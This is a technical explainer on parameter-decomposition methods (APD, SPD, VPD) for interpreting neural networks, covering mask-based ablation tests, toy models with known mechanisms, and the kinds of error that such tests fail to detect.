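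The weaker claim is easy to satisfy. Bushnaq and colleagues also used selected-only masks to find a six-part explanation of "his" on the prince prompt. When they ran the princess prompt with only those six parts on, the network predicted "his". The same prompt can therefore yield either pronoun, depending on which six parts are on, so getting the right word from a small set of parts is not good evidence that the network produced it that way.

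Removing parts from the otherwise intact network is a better test of whether they matter. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed just one of the six parts, the one in layer 3 that writes the information about gender at "lost", the network's top prediction changed from "her" to "his". This supports their suggestion that the network predicts a male pronoun unless the text contradicts it. The six parts also correspond almost exactly to the parts with the strongest estimated influence in the two main pathways of the 150-part explanation.

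The six parts are therefore probably among the main reasons the network favours "her", but they don't show how it suppresses other words. Bushnaq and colleagues describe them as sufficient to produce the output, but as a much smaller set than the parts involved in producing it. The six may be enough for someone who wants to know where the network gets the information about gender. Predicting the effect of an edit also requires knowing the suppressors, because the edit might remove one of them and leave the part it counteracts in place.

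### A removal that selected-only masks miss

After "< u , v", the network gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Worst-case masks produced an explanation with 158 parts, while selected-only masks produced one with 14. The smaller explanation predicts ">" correctly when all other parts are off but fails completely under worst-case masks.

This case allows a more direct comparison, because Bushnaq and colleagues removed the same parts from the original network and from the explanation. The 158-part explanation includes five parts that write the output of layer 1's attention at "v". Removing them from the original network cut the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015, so the prediction depends on them. When the five parts were removed from the explanation, the probability fell to 0.021 under worst-case masks (the figure before the removal isn't given) but stayed at about 1.000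 under selected-only masks.

A researcher who relied on selected-only masks would therefore conclude that layer 1's attention plays no role, even though removing it from the real network destroys the prediction. The reason is probably the same as in the example with A, B and C. Turning off the parts that support other continuations gives ">" such a large lead that losing layer 1's contribution hardly matters.

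The mistake would change the account of how the network closes brackets. In the larger explanation, attention in layer 1 brings information about the open bracket to "v". This helps trigger a search in layer 2 for an earlier opening symbol, which retrieves more detail about the type of bracket. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed layer 2's attention output at "v" from the original network, the probability of ">" fell to 0.02 and that of ")" rose from 0.079 to 0.279. The network still predicted a closing bracket but could no longer identify the correct type. The pathway they trace through the 14-part explanation runs from the opening bracket through the layer 0 MLP to layer 2, so a reader would think the network performs one retrieval when it performs two in sequence.

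The drawback of a longer list is that some of its parts do little that is specific to brackets. Removing all but one of layer 3's attention output parts lowers the probability of ">" only from 0.547 to 0.498. Removing the last one as well essentially destroys the prediction, but Bushnaq and colleagues think this is because it sets the typical size of the activations, which many later parts depend on. They argue that all 150 parts in the princess explanation probably play some role, since the optimizer would otherwise have dropped them. That is plausible, but an optimizer can stop before removing every part it could. Removing the 150 parts from the original network one at a time would show which have a measurable effect by themselves, although it could miss parts that other parts can substitute for.

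### Does the same fault affect other circuits?

Researchers have been looking for small subnetworks, usually called circuits, since well before parameter decomposition. These circuits are typically made of units such as neurons or attention heads. Some methods learn a mask for each unit and look for the smallest set of units that still performs a task when the rest are off. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that any such method is likely to produce misleading circuits unless it also searches for worst-case masks, and that this criticism applies to a large fraction of published work on finding subnetworks.

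Their evidence for this comes from only a handful of predictions by one small model, and they did not run a worst-case search on anyone else's circuits. Other methods also differ in ways that could matter. Many fit one set of masks to a large number of prompts, so any cancellation between removed units has to work on all those prompts. Some, including Subnetwork Probing, penalize the KL divergence from the original network, which discourages overshooting. Researchers who say only that a circuit is sufficient for a task have not claimed that the other units can be removed in any combination. Still, a method that always removes the same units together never tests what happens when some of them are restored, whatever loss it uses.

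#### Earlier tests of circuits

In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a test called causal scrubbing. It replaces activations inside a network with activations from other inputs wherever a proposed explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. The test is demanding because it treats every path from input to output separately. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the full test is often impractical.

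Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined the simpler tests that most researchers used instead. They mainly studied a circuit in GPT-2 for completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The score was how far the circuit's output for the right name exceeded its output for the wrong one, as a percentage of the same difference in the full model. The circuit's discoverers had reported 87 per cent. Miller and colleagues got scores above 100 per cent and below 0 by changing how they removed the rest of the network, for example by cutting connections instead of whole units, or by using activations from another prompt instead of an average. The average score also hid large differences between prompts, some of which scored tens of thousands of per cent.

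They concluded that the method used to remove a unit partly defines the task being tested. Setting a unit's activation to zero also deletes information that is the same on every prompt, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. Replacing the activation with its average keeps that information. A circuit may therefore pass one test and fail the other without either test being wrong.

Parameter decomposition avoids that choice, because removing a part of the weights doesn't require a substitute activation. But the result still depends heavily on the method of removal, which is why the six-part explanation got very different scores. Miller and colleagues urged researchers to report the worst case as well as the average, but they meant the worst result across prompts when the method of removal is fixed, rather than the worst way to remove parts on a single prompt.

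#### Evidence from weight-sparse models

The best outside evidence on learned masks comes from a different kind of model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They then pruned the models to isolate the units responsible for each of several simple tasks. These circuits were small and often easy to interpret.

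Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, largely reproduced these results and then checked whether the circuits matched what the original models were doing. The models had learned to complete sentences about a named person with "he" or "she". In one test, he pruned a model for a nonsense task, answering "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The pruning found about 30 units that did this with over 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real task. The original model had no reason to contain a mechanism for the nonsense task, so the pruning must have created one by choosing what to remove.

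In another circuit, an attention head that attended mainly to the person's name in the original model attended evenly to all the words after pruning. As with the brackets, the circuit gave the right answer without a step that the original model used. It could do so because the remaining units responded strongly only to names.

Drori also tested circuits on new prompts. The task was to choose the pronoun that matched the first of two names, as in "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". Every prompt used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. He pruned the same model 100 times from different starting points and kept the 77 circuits that performed well. When both names had the same gender, the original model was right 81 per cent of the time, but many of the circuits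 gave the right pronoun a probability near zero. These circuits used the shortcut, which the original model can't have been relying on.

Some of the circuits also benefited from layer normalization, an operation that rescales activations to a standard size. Pruning shrinks the activations, so the final rescaling amplifies whatever is left, and a few units can have an effect that normally takes many. When Drori fixed the rescaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger, and their performance on new prompts improved in one model but worsened in another.

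These results support the view that pruning with a single set of removals can produce convincing but wrong circuits, even when it uses many prompts. Drori didn't try worst-case masks, so the results don't show whether they would fix the problem. In a comment on his post, one of the developers of parameter decomposition reported seeing similar things and recommended removing random or worst-case subsets instead. The developer said that someone pruning a very large network can get almost any result from very few units, by removing important units whose effects cancel. Random subsets may not be enough, because the 14-part explanation of "her" was found using them and also failed.

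Drori thinks causal scrubbing is a step in the right direction but may be too strict, a worry that also applies to unlimited worst-case searches. He tried his own measure, which counted how many of a model's 20 or so most important units, judged by removing each one, appeared in the circuit. Every circuit he looked at scored badly. But many of the missing units seemed only to keep activations in their normal range, much like the layer 3 part in the bracket example, so he doubted that their absence was a serious fault.

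He expects attribution graphs, which trace the influence of one unit on another, to be more faithful than his pruned circuits, because the usual way of pruning the graphs doesn't directly optimize the final prediction. But attribution graphs can also be unfaithful. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model in which such graphs reproduced the behaviour but replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps.

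Drori's nonsense task would also be a useful control for explanations built from subcomponents. A researcher could choose a word that the network considers almost impossible after "The princess lost" and use the same procedure to explain it. If selected-only masks also produced a short explanation for that word, the shortness of the explanation for "her" would be very weak evidence that it is faithful. Worst-case masks should make such an explanation impossible, since the search could restore the parts that make the word unlikely.

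## Trying the method on networks whose mechanisms are known

Nobody has an independent account of how the 67-million-parameter model predicts "her" after "The princess lost", so researchers can check an explanation of that prediction only by running more tests on it. With a small network trained on a simple task, they can often work out the mechanisms beforehand and compare a decomposition with them directly. This comparison also checks the tests, which are too weak if they pass a decomposition that doesn't match the mechanisms. The evidence for APD and SPD in 2025 came almost entirely from toy networks of this kind.

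### Five features in a plane

The simplest toy is a model of superposition that Nelson Elhage and colleagues published in 2022. It squeezes a list of numbers, most of them zero, into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover the list:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with 0. In the smaller version, x has five entries (features) and W has two rows and five columns. Each column is the direction in a plane that stands for one feature. After training, the five columns point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

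Braun and colleagues take the true parts to be five rank-one matrices that add up to W, each with one column of W and zeros elsewhere. Suppose, for illustration, that every column has length 1.2 and every entry of b is −0.45. If only the first feature is on and equals 1, the first output is 1.44 − 0.45 = 0.99. The two neighbouring columns are 72 degrees away, so their outputs before ReLU are 1.44 × 0.309 − 0.45, or about −0.005. The other two are further below zero, and ReLU turns all four into 0. Removing the other four columns therefore leaves the output unchanged. SVD could not produce all five matrices, because W has only rank two.

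To compare a decomposition with these parts, researchers take each column of W and find the part whose corresponding column is closest to it in direction. They then record the cosine similarity between the two columns and the ratio of their lengths. The table gives averages over all columns, and a perfect decomposition would score 1 on both.

| Network | Cosine, APD | Cosine, SPD | Length ratio, APD | Length ratio, SPD |
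|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with an identity matrix | – | 1.000 | – | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with an identity matrix | – | 1.000 | – | 1.031 |

APD's parts pointed in the right directions but were too short, by about 11 per cent in the smaller network. Their sum still equalled W, so the missing length must have been in other parts. The decomposition therefore passed the weight check even though about a tenth of each mechanism was in the wrong parts. Braun and colleagues suspected that the parts had learned small amounts of one another's columns to reproduce noise in the network's output, and that APD's penalty on the size of the active matrices made this worse. SPD penalises importances instead of sizes, and its parts have almost exactly the right length.

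A high cosine is weak evidence in two dimensions, because the best of 20 random directions in a plane would have an average cosine of about 0.98 with any given column. A close match by chance is much less likely in ten dimensions, so the larger network provides better evidence. For the smaller network, the number of subcomponents used is stronger evidence than the cosines. Bushnaq and colleagues gave SPD 20 subcomponents, and it used only five, one for each column, leaving the other 15 close to zero.

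### Copying a plane unchanged

The last two rows of the table come from a test for feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix between W and Wᵀ, so the network copies the plane unchanged before reading from it. This is the situation in the earlier example, where the decomposition used 18 specialised subcomponents although two were enough. A correct decomposition should use two subcomponents for the identity matrix in the smaller network and ten in the larger one, and nearly all of them should be important on every input.

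SPD found exactly those numbers, so it used seven parts in all for the smaller network and 50 for the larger one. APD failed on this model. SPD trains only on random masks, so the result also shows that random masks can prevent splitting without a worst-case search, at least in a network this simple. The result doesn't identify two particular subcomponents as correct, because the identity can be split in many ways.

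### More functions than neurons

Braun and colleagues designed a harder network, which they call a toy model of compressed computation. It receives 100 numbers between −1 and 1, most of them zero, and for each number x it should output x + ReLU(x). A direct connection carries x to the output, so the MLP only has to compute the 100 ReLU terms, but it has just 50 neurons. The trained network spreads each function over several neurons, which works better than giving one neuron to each of 50 functions and ignoring the rest.

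The check compares a part with the whole network by calculating each neuron's contribution in both. The contribution is how strongly the neuron reads a given input multiplied by how strongly it writes to the matching output. If a neuron reads input 7 with strength 0.5 and writes to output 7 with strength 0.8, its contribution is 0.4. The correct part for input 7 should have roughly the same 50 contributions as the whole network.

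APD found a part for each of the 100 functions. Braun and colleagues then removed half of the parts at random, sparing those that the current input needed. In most runs the error rose only slightly, and it rose much more when they removed the needed parts as well. But the errors in the runs that spared the needed parts fell into two clusters, because some parts also held a piece of a second function, and removing them increased the error whenever the input used that function. Random removal exposed this fault even though the decomposition matched the network well with only its selected parts on.

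SPD split the MLP's input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one for each function, and their neuron contributions closely match the network's. Bushnaq and colleagues gave SPD exactly 100 subcomponents for this matrix, so it could not have split the functions any further, which makes the result less impressive. The output matrix also had 100 available, but SPD used only 50. Many of these were important even when the input contained a single feature, so Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that all 50 form one component of rank 50.

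The researchers also tried both methods on networks whose neurons were divided between layers, so that each function needed weights from more than one MLP. With two layers of 25 neurons, APD found parts that spanned both layers, but more of them served two functions than in the one-layer network. SPD handled both the two-layer network and a three-layer network with 51 neurons and 102 functions. These runs had 400 and 500 subcomponents per matrix, far more than they needed, and SPD still used only one per function in each input matrix, which is better evidence against splitting than the one-layer result.

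In the two-layer network, the parts' contributions were slightly too large, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not understand why. The results for both deeper networks depended on the random seed. Each SPD subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, so someone has to group the subcomponents of a mechanism that spans layers. The researchers used their knowledge of the right answer to do this, so the experiment shows that SPD can find the subcomponents but not that it can group them.

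### Masks below zero

The compressed-computation network also produced a wrong decomposition whose cause took almost a year to find. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the weight of the penalty on importances. When the weight was too low, several subcomponents of the input matrix were important for the same function. When it was too high, the output matrix broke up into about one subcomponent per feature, instead of 50 subcomponents that work together. In 2025, they attributed this to the penalty.

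Much of the fault lay in how SPD calculated importances. The predictor's raw output can be any number, and SPD has to convert it into an importance between 0 and 1. Replacing negative numbers with 0 would make the gradient zero there, and a subcomponent that the predictor had wrongly switched off might never recover. SPD therefore kept negative numbers but divided them by 100, so a raw output of −10 gave an importance of −0.1. The mask formula then allows masks as low as −0.1, which runs the subcomponent in reverse at 10 per cent of its strength. Bushnaq and colleagues had reasoned that a truly unimportant subcomponent could usually be scaled below zero without harm.

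In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues reported that negative masks had made training unstable. VPD keeps every mask at 0 or above and uses the small slope only when it calculates gradients. They found that the false splitting at high penalties "largely disappears" with this change, but they published no figures for it.

They don't explain how negative masks caused the splitting. The masks may have given the predictor some control over parts that were supposed to make no difference. Under random masks, a part with an importance of 0 runs at 50 per cent of its strength on average, while a part with an importance of −0.1 runs at 45 per cent. The importance penalty treated every negative value as 0, so the predictor could make such adjustments without increasing the penalty.

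The tests did show signs of a problem, since the split decomposition had high reconstruction errors and many importances well below 1. But it divided the output matrix into roughly one part per feature, much as APD had. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute APD's result to a poor choice of k, the number of parts kept on each input. The two methods produced similar wrong results for different reasons, so agreement between methods is not strong evidence that a decomposition is right.

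### Does the sum leave anything to find?

A reader of the SPD paper objected in an online discussion that the method could hardly find anything, because its parts have to add up to the weights. The reader argued that if a matrix's features are few enough to form an exact basis (a set of independent directions), SPD returns one part for each feature, and otherwise it returns the whole matrix as a single block.

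The objection is correct for a matrix that copies its input. Suppose the input has m dimensions and contains k features, with directions f₁ to f_k, and we want one part per feature that copies that feature correctly. Part i is then f_i p_iᵀ, where the read vector p_i satisfies p_i · f_i = 1. Its diagonal entries add up to p_i · f_i = 1, so the diagonals of all k parts add up to k. The diagonal of the m-by-m identity matrix adds up to m, so the parts can sum to the identity only if k = m.

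For example, three features spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane need three parts, and if each part projects onto its own feature's direction, the three add up to 1.5 times the identity. The reader thought superposition should look like this, because if the network uses the same weights for several computations, the parts should add up to more than the weights.

The toy results fit the reader's description. In the compressed-computation network, the 100 features enter the input matrix as independent directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, and SPD found one part for each feature. It returned the output matrix and the inserted identity matrices as blocks.

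One of the method's developers replied that returning a block is correct when the network applies a single linear map to everything. Splitting such a map by feature would add structure that the network doesn't have. Most matrices, however, feed into nonlinear functions, and the tests compare outputs after those functions are applied, so a part only has to supply what affects the output.

The pentagon network illustrates the reply. Its second matrix, Wᵀ, reads five feature directions from a two-dimensional space. When the first feature is on, Wᵀ sends a signal to the first output and a weaker one to the two neighbouring outputs, but ReLU removes the weaker one. The part for that feature can therefore write only to the first output. The five resulting parts add up exactly to Wᵀ.

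The developer added that superposition allows more features than dimensions, but not more circuits than weights. In the team's theoretical models, the weights of the separate circuits sum to the weights of the network. The reader also doubted that SPD could return more parts than the larger of a matrix's two dimensions. The developer acknowledged that none of the toy networks in the paper directly shows that it can, and had only a preliminary result from a tiny language model. A network that recognises more word pairs than it has dimensions would be a good test. The developer expected SPD to find one part of the MLP's input matrix for each pair, whereas the reader's argument suggests that SPD would miss them.

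### How well known are the known mechanisms?

The two 2025 papers differ on the correct decomposition of the compressed-computation network's output matrix. Braun and colleagues claimed one part per function. A few months later, Bushnaq and colleagues, who had all worked on the first paper, concluded that the whole matrix was one mechanism. They pointed out that some of APD's parts held pieces of a second function while SPD's don't, and that the neuron contributions of SPD's parts are closer to the network's. Treating the matrix as one mechanism also fits theoretical work on superposition, in which writing out each function's result through separate weights would create a lot of noise.

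Their case is plausible, but it rests partly on SPD's own output. They were unsure beforehand which answer was right, so the output matrix can't also serve as an independent test of SPD. The reader who objected to the sum requirement did not accept the new answer either, and expected a separate output part for each computation.

Researchers also disagree about what the network does as a whole. Its designers hoped it would perform computation in superposition, in which a network can compute more functions than it has neurons because only a few of the functions are needed at once. Even in their first paper, they suspected that it depended less on this sparsity than the theory predicts, so they chose the more neutral name "compressed computation". Later in 2025, Jai Bhagat, Stefan Heimersheim (one of the designers) and two others argued that the network was probably making use of noise rather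 than computing in superposition.

The noise arises because the network represents each of its 100 features as a random direction in the 1,000-dimensional space, and two such directions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.03. The direct connection therefore adds a little of each active feature to every other output. Training compares the outputs with exact targets, so the MLP can lower its error by correcting some of this noise as well as by computing ReLUs. The random directions also stay fixed during training, so the network, unlike an ordinary one, can't rearrange its features to limit the interference. The developer who answered the objection agreed that all this makes the network a worse testbed than the team had hoped.

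SPD's parts still match the network's neuron contributions. But the 100 "true" parts of the input matrix came from the task's 100 functions, not from an analysis of the trained weights. If some of those weights exist to correct noise, one part per function may not fully describe the matrix.

Even the pentagon's five parts are not fully independent of the method. Braun and colleagues call them "reasonable candidates" because few are needed on any input, they add up to W, and each has rank one. APD trains its parts to have much the same properties. Recovering the five matrices therefore shows that training can find the solution that best meets these criteria, but not that the criteria are right. A network with handwritten weights partly avoids this problem, because its author knows what each weight is for. Braun and colleagues also tried APD on such a network, which computes a gated trigonometric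 function across several layers.

### A transformer that copies

Christensen and Smith chose a task that is closer to language. They trained a transformer with two single-head attention layers and no MLPs on sequences of random tokens. A special token appears once at a random place and again at the end, and the network has to predict the token that followed it the first time. In the sequence "7 4 S 9 2 S", the answer is 9.

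Researchers know how this kind of network solves the task. In the first layer, the 9 attends to the token before it and picks up the information that it follows an S. In the second layer, the final S uses that information to attend to the 9 and copy it. Attention heads that do this are called induction heads and also occur in large language models.

The decomposition has 16 subcomponents. The query and key matrices of both layers and the first layer's value matrix have one each, and these are important mostly at the expected positions. The second layer's value matrix has 11, probably because it has to carry the identity of any of 128 tokens. When Christensen and Smith withheld information about position from the query at the token to be copied, that token's attention to the S before it dropped from 1.0 to 0.09. This fits the expected first step, which depends on position.

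The usual errors were tiny, at 0.000000003 for the weights and 0.0001 for selected-only reconstruction. But the attention patterns in the first layer differed from the original network's by a KL divergence of 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second. The difference may be harmless, because training counted only the final prediction, which most tokens' attention in the first layer does not affect. Measuring the divergence at the copied token alone would show whether it is. Christensen and Smith also trained directly on selected-only error, which makes a low value easy to achieve, and they did not search for worst-case masks. They acknowledge that ground truth is hard to establish even for toy transformers, and that their evidence comes largely from ablations.

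### From toys to language models

The toy results show that the approach can work. Gradient descent can find parts that don't line up with single neurons, that outnumber the rank of their matrix, and that together form mechanisms spanning several layers. There would be little reason to try the method on a language model if it had failed on a toy model as simple as the pentagon.

Toy networks are a poor guide to which tests are sufficient, since random masks were enough for many of them but not for language models. A toy network has few unimportant parts on any input, so random masks are much more likely to produce a damaging combination than when there are thousands of such parts.

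The settings don't carry over easily either. Bushnaq and colleagues note that in an ideal network, where inactive mechanisms had no effect and training had no noise, any importance penalty above zero would favour the right decomposition. Real networks don't meet these conditions, so researchers have to balance the penalty against accuracy. They can see which setting gives the expected parts in a toy model, but for a language model they have only the error measures and L0 to guide them.

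Toy data also uses every mechanism in the network many times, whereas a text sample may never use some of a language model's mechanisms. Christensen and Smith warn that when the data uses only a small part of a model, training can use the inactive parts to form new computations that the original model never performed. They had this problem when they decomposed GPT-2-small on two sentences, so they masked only some of the matrices at a time to prevent the decomposition from relying on any of its parts being consistently in use.

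More fundamentally, a language model may not have a single correct decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) say in a footnote that calling their parts the "ground truth" mechanisms assumes that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

Their 2025 paper proposes a test between the two cases, in which a known mechanism is put into a real language model. A researcher could insert an identity matrix at some layer, which would not change the model's behaviour, and check whether the decomposition returns it as a single high-rank component. The embedding matrix allows a similar check without inserting anything, because each token in the vocabulary should have its own mechanism there, but the decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model left that matrix out.

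## Errors that ablation tests do not detect

A future decomposition of a language model might keep its error low even under the most damaging masks anyone could find. Its unimportant parts could then be removed in any combination with little change to the output, but the decomposition might still have the wrong parts. Ablation tests measure how removing parts affects the output on a sample of text. They don't test what each part contains, how the parts work together, or what happens on other text.

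### Unrelated circuits in one part

A rank-one matrix has one read vector and one write vector, but it can contain two circuits if they share either vector. Suppose circuit A outputs (2, 3) times the first number in its input, and circuit B outputs (2, 3) times the second. The matrix for A has rows (2, 0) and (3, 0), and the matrix for B has rows (0, 2) and (0, 3). Their sum has rows (2, 2) and (3, 3), which also has rank one. If the first number represents a month and the second a programming language, and no text uses both, the sum is a single part that either of two unrelated inputs can activate.

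No ablation test gives this merger a worse score. On a text about months, the merged part has an importance of 1, so its mask must be 1. If the parts were separate, B would have an importance of 0 there, and the search could include any mask for it. Merging therefore only removes masks from the search, so it can lower the worst-case error but never raise it. L0 is also the same for both decompositions, because each text needs only one part in either. If a text used both circuits, the merged decomposition would need one part instead of two, so it would look more minimal.

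Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example from a theoretical model of superposition. The model fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers only 21 neurons wide, and only one circuit is active at a time. The circuits form groups of eight that start or end at exactly the same neurons, so each group sums to a rank-one matrix. Eight parts can then replace the 64 circuits, and each part is important exactly when one of its eight circuits is. The importance penalty is the same for both decompositions, so it does not favor separating the circuits.

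The VPD team noticed subcomponents with two roles in some real decompositions. These could have arisen in a similar way. A subcomponent writes u when the activations point along its read vector and −u when they point the opposite way. If one circuit writes u in response to a feature f, and another writes −u in response to a feature h, their weights sum to u(f − h)ᵀ, which is a single subcomponent whose role depends on the sign of its activation.

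### A penalty on frequent use

VPD discourages mergers with a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of positions at which a part is important. If every importance is 0 or 1 and a part is important at s positions in a batch, its total cost, up to a constant factor, is

s + ½ s log₂(1 + s)

where the first term is the ordinary importance penalty and the second is the frequency penalty. A merged part that is important at 1,000 positions costs about 5,980. Two separate parts that are important at 500 positions each cost about 5,480 together, or 8 per cent less. Splitting a merged group of eight circuits into parts with 125 positions each would save 25 per cent.

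Bushnaq and colleagues chose this form of the penalty mostly by trial and error, but they also justify it with information theory. A computer stores each part with limited precision, and the rounding error affects the output wherever the part is important. A part that matters at more positions must be stored more precisely to keep the total error down, and the extra bits needed grow with the logarithm of the number of positions. They report that too weak a penalty tends to produce fewer parts, each with too many meanings.

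The penalty discourages merging only if the circuits are rarely needed together. Suppose A and B are each important at 500 positions and share 75 of them. A merged part would be important at 925 positions, and its penalty would be almost exactly the same as the total for the two separate parts. With an overlap of more than about 15 per cent, merging any circuits that can share a rank-one matrix lowers the penalty. One of VPD's developers acknowledged in an online discussion that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if the network used all of them at every position.

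A tester could look for mergers by sorting the texts on which a part is important, either by topic or by the sign of the part's activation. If the texts fall into two clusters, the tester can split the read vector in two, mark each piece as important only on its own cluster, and repeat the worst-case search. In the example, the split turns (1, 1) into (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the error stays low, the original part was a merger by the method's own standards.

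Some subcomponents in the main decomposition would be good candidates for splitting. An automated labeller described one value subcomponent in layer 1 as distinguishing function words (positive) from content words (negative), and found no clear pattern in one of the output subcomponents. The first may be a single contrast that the network uses rather than two circuits, and splitting it would help to determine which.

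### What the importance predictor contributes

The importance predictor is about 19 times as large as the matrices it helps describe, and it can attend to later tokens, which the original network cannot do.

Letting the predictor see later words is reasonable because the network may store information at one position and use it several words later. Whether a subcomponent matters at "princess" can therefore depend on whether a pronoun follows. But a predictor this large could also perform some of the computation attributed to the subcomponents. This concern is an inference from the predictor's size and inputs, not an observed failure.

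The choice of parts can carry far more information than the answer. Choosing 205 of 9,972 live subcomponents takes about 1,400 bits, while specifying one of the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary takes fewer than 16. A predictor could therefore, in principle, compute the answer itself and select whichever parts produce it. The selection can decide the answer, as with the earlier princess prompt, where six parts taken from another prompt made the network predict "his".

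If the decomposition passed under every permitted mask, the predictor could not influence the output in this way, because turning all the unselected parts back on would not change the output. The published decomposition withstands only short searches for masks that make it fail, so its predictor could still influence the output.

Even with perfect robustness, the predictor could mislead people about what a part does. One query subcomponent in layer 1 responds strongly to most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", but it is usually important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this to two key subcomponents that respond to those words. The query subcomponent affects attention only if one of those words appears earlier in the text. Someone who looked only at its importances would conclude that it detects phrases like "there is", but it detects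 only the verb, and the key subcomponents detect the earlier word. Comparing a part's importances with its activations, as the team did here, can expose this mistake.

Researchers could test the predictor more directly by training smaller predictors for the same subcomponents, or one that cannot attend to later tokens, and measuring how much the errors and L0 change. They could also give a full-sized predictor an arbitrary set of parts, such as those from SVD. If the arbitrary parts scored nearly as well as VPD's, most of VPD's score would be due to the predictor. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend making the predictor between half and twice as deep as the network it describes, but say they have explored this setting less than some others. They expect larger networks to need larger predictors, so the problem won't disappear with scale.

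### Matching outputs on one kind of text

The main tests compare only the final predictions, so they can fail to detect that a masked network reaches similar predictions through a different computation. For example, the small explanation of the closing bracket skipped a step in layer 1. Comparing hidden activations would reveal some of these differences. When the VPD team added a penalty on differences in hidden activations to the training loss, the mean squared error under random masks fell from 0.41 to 0.33.

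Bushnaq and colleagues do not want this error to reach zero, because a perfect match would also reproduce the noise from unused circuits. A moderate error is therefore hard to interpret, since it could be harmless noise or a missing step. Removing the same part from the original and masked networks is more informative. If the damage is very different, the two networks probably compute their outputs in different ways.

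The tests also cover only one distribution of text, a subset of the Pile. If the network uses a mechanism once per million positions, a batch of 128 texts has a 6 per cent chance of including an instance. The worst-case score on that batch will usually be the same whether the decomposition describes the mechanism correctly, incorrectly or not at all.

Common mechanisms can also be hard to tell apart if they always occur together in the sample. Suppose every French text in the sample is a recipe and every recipe is in French. A decomposition could put half the weights of the French circuit into the part for recipes. Both parts would then be important on exactly the same texts, so no permitted mask could separate them. The mistake would show up on an English recipe, where the French weights in the recipe part should be unnecessary.

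Repeating the tests on new kinds of text is therefore worthwhile, but a higher error could mean either that the subcomponents don't fit the new text or that the predictor is assigning them the wrong importances. To distinguish these, a tester could keep the subcomponents fixed and optimise the importances directly on the new text, as the VPD team did for single prompts. If the error returns to its usual level at a similar L0, the predictor caused the increase.

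### Which parts matter and how they interact

A list of important parts does not explain how the network combines them. To trace the connections in their case studies, Bushnaq and colleagues drew attribution graphs, in which the influence of part 1 on a later part 2 is

(∂a₂/∂a₁) × a₁ × g₁

where a₁ and a₂ are the activations of the two parts and g₁ is the importance of part 1.

An attribution graph, unlike a computational graph, does not contain enough information to calculate the output. Suppose two parts have activations p and q, and a later part has the activation ReLU(p + q − 1). When p and q are both 1, the result is 1, and each earlier part has an attribution of 1. A network that computed p + q − 1 without the ReLU would have the same result and attributions, and removing either earlier part would lower the result to 0 in both networks. But when p and q are both 0, the first network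 gives 0 and the second gives −1, so the attribution graph for one input is not enough to determine which rule the network follows.

Bushnaq and colleagues say their explanations are incomplete for this reason. The queries, keys, values and MLP up-projections should be fairly easy to explain, because they depend almost linearly on earlier parts. The MLP down-projections and attention outputs are harder, because their inputs pass through neurons or attention heads first. In principle, a single neuron's response could depend on every subcomponent of the up-projection at once.

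As a first check, the team measured how often pairs of up-projection subcomponents make large contributions to the same neurons at the same positions. They scaled the measure so that a subcomponent's interaction with itself is 1. In layer 0, most pairs scored well below 1. Strong interactions were largely between subcomponents in the same group, or involved a few subcomponents that interact with almost all the others. This is encouraging, but the measure is crude and ignores whether an interaction affects the final output.

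Layer 1 had many more strong interactions, which Bushnaq and colleagues took as a further sign that its decomposition is "somewhat pathological". The usual tests average over the whole network, so they would not show that one particular layer is bad. The team's three detailed examples of attention, including the linking verbs, also come from layer 1.

Those examples do go further than a list of important parts. Before the softmax, the attention score between two positions is an exact sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents:

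Σ (v_q · x)(u_q · R u_k)(v_k · y)

where x and y are the activations at the two positions and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between them. One pair, with subcomponents that are important at 96.7 and 99.8 per cent of positions, adds most to the score at short distances in several heads. This suggests that the pair makes the network attend to recent words. When the team removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent words fell sharply across those heads, while removing other query subcomponents made no visible difference. An explanation of the MLPs would need similar predictions about how particular neurons respond, tested on inputs that nobody used to form the explanation.

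### Parts in the wrong group

Ablation tests cannot show whether researchers have grouped subcomponents into mechanisms correctly, because unimportant subcomponents that pass when each has its own mask also pass when they share one. Even a grouping that put all 9,972 live subcomponents into a single mechanism would pass.

The clustering procedure relies on the length of the description instead. Its cost is

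Σ s_i (log₂ k + α r_i)

where k is the number of groups, s_i is the number of positions at which group i is important, r_i is the number of subcomponents in it, and α is a weight that the user chooses. Larger groups mean fewer names to list but more subcomponents to inspect whenever a group is important. With 10,000 groups and α = 10, for example, merging two equally common subcomponents shortens the description if each is important at more than about 60 per cent of the positions where the other is.

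Some of the resulting groups look sensible, such as one with a value subcomponent from layer 1 and two from layer 2, all important mainly on opening angle brackets. But two mechanisms that simply occur in the same texts would also end up in the same group.

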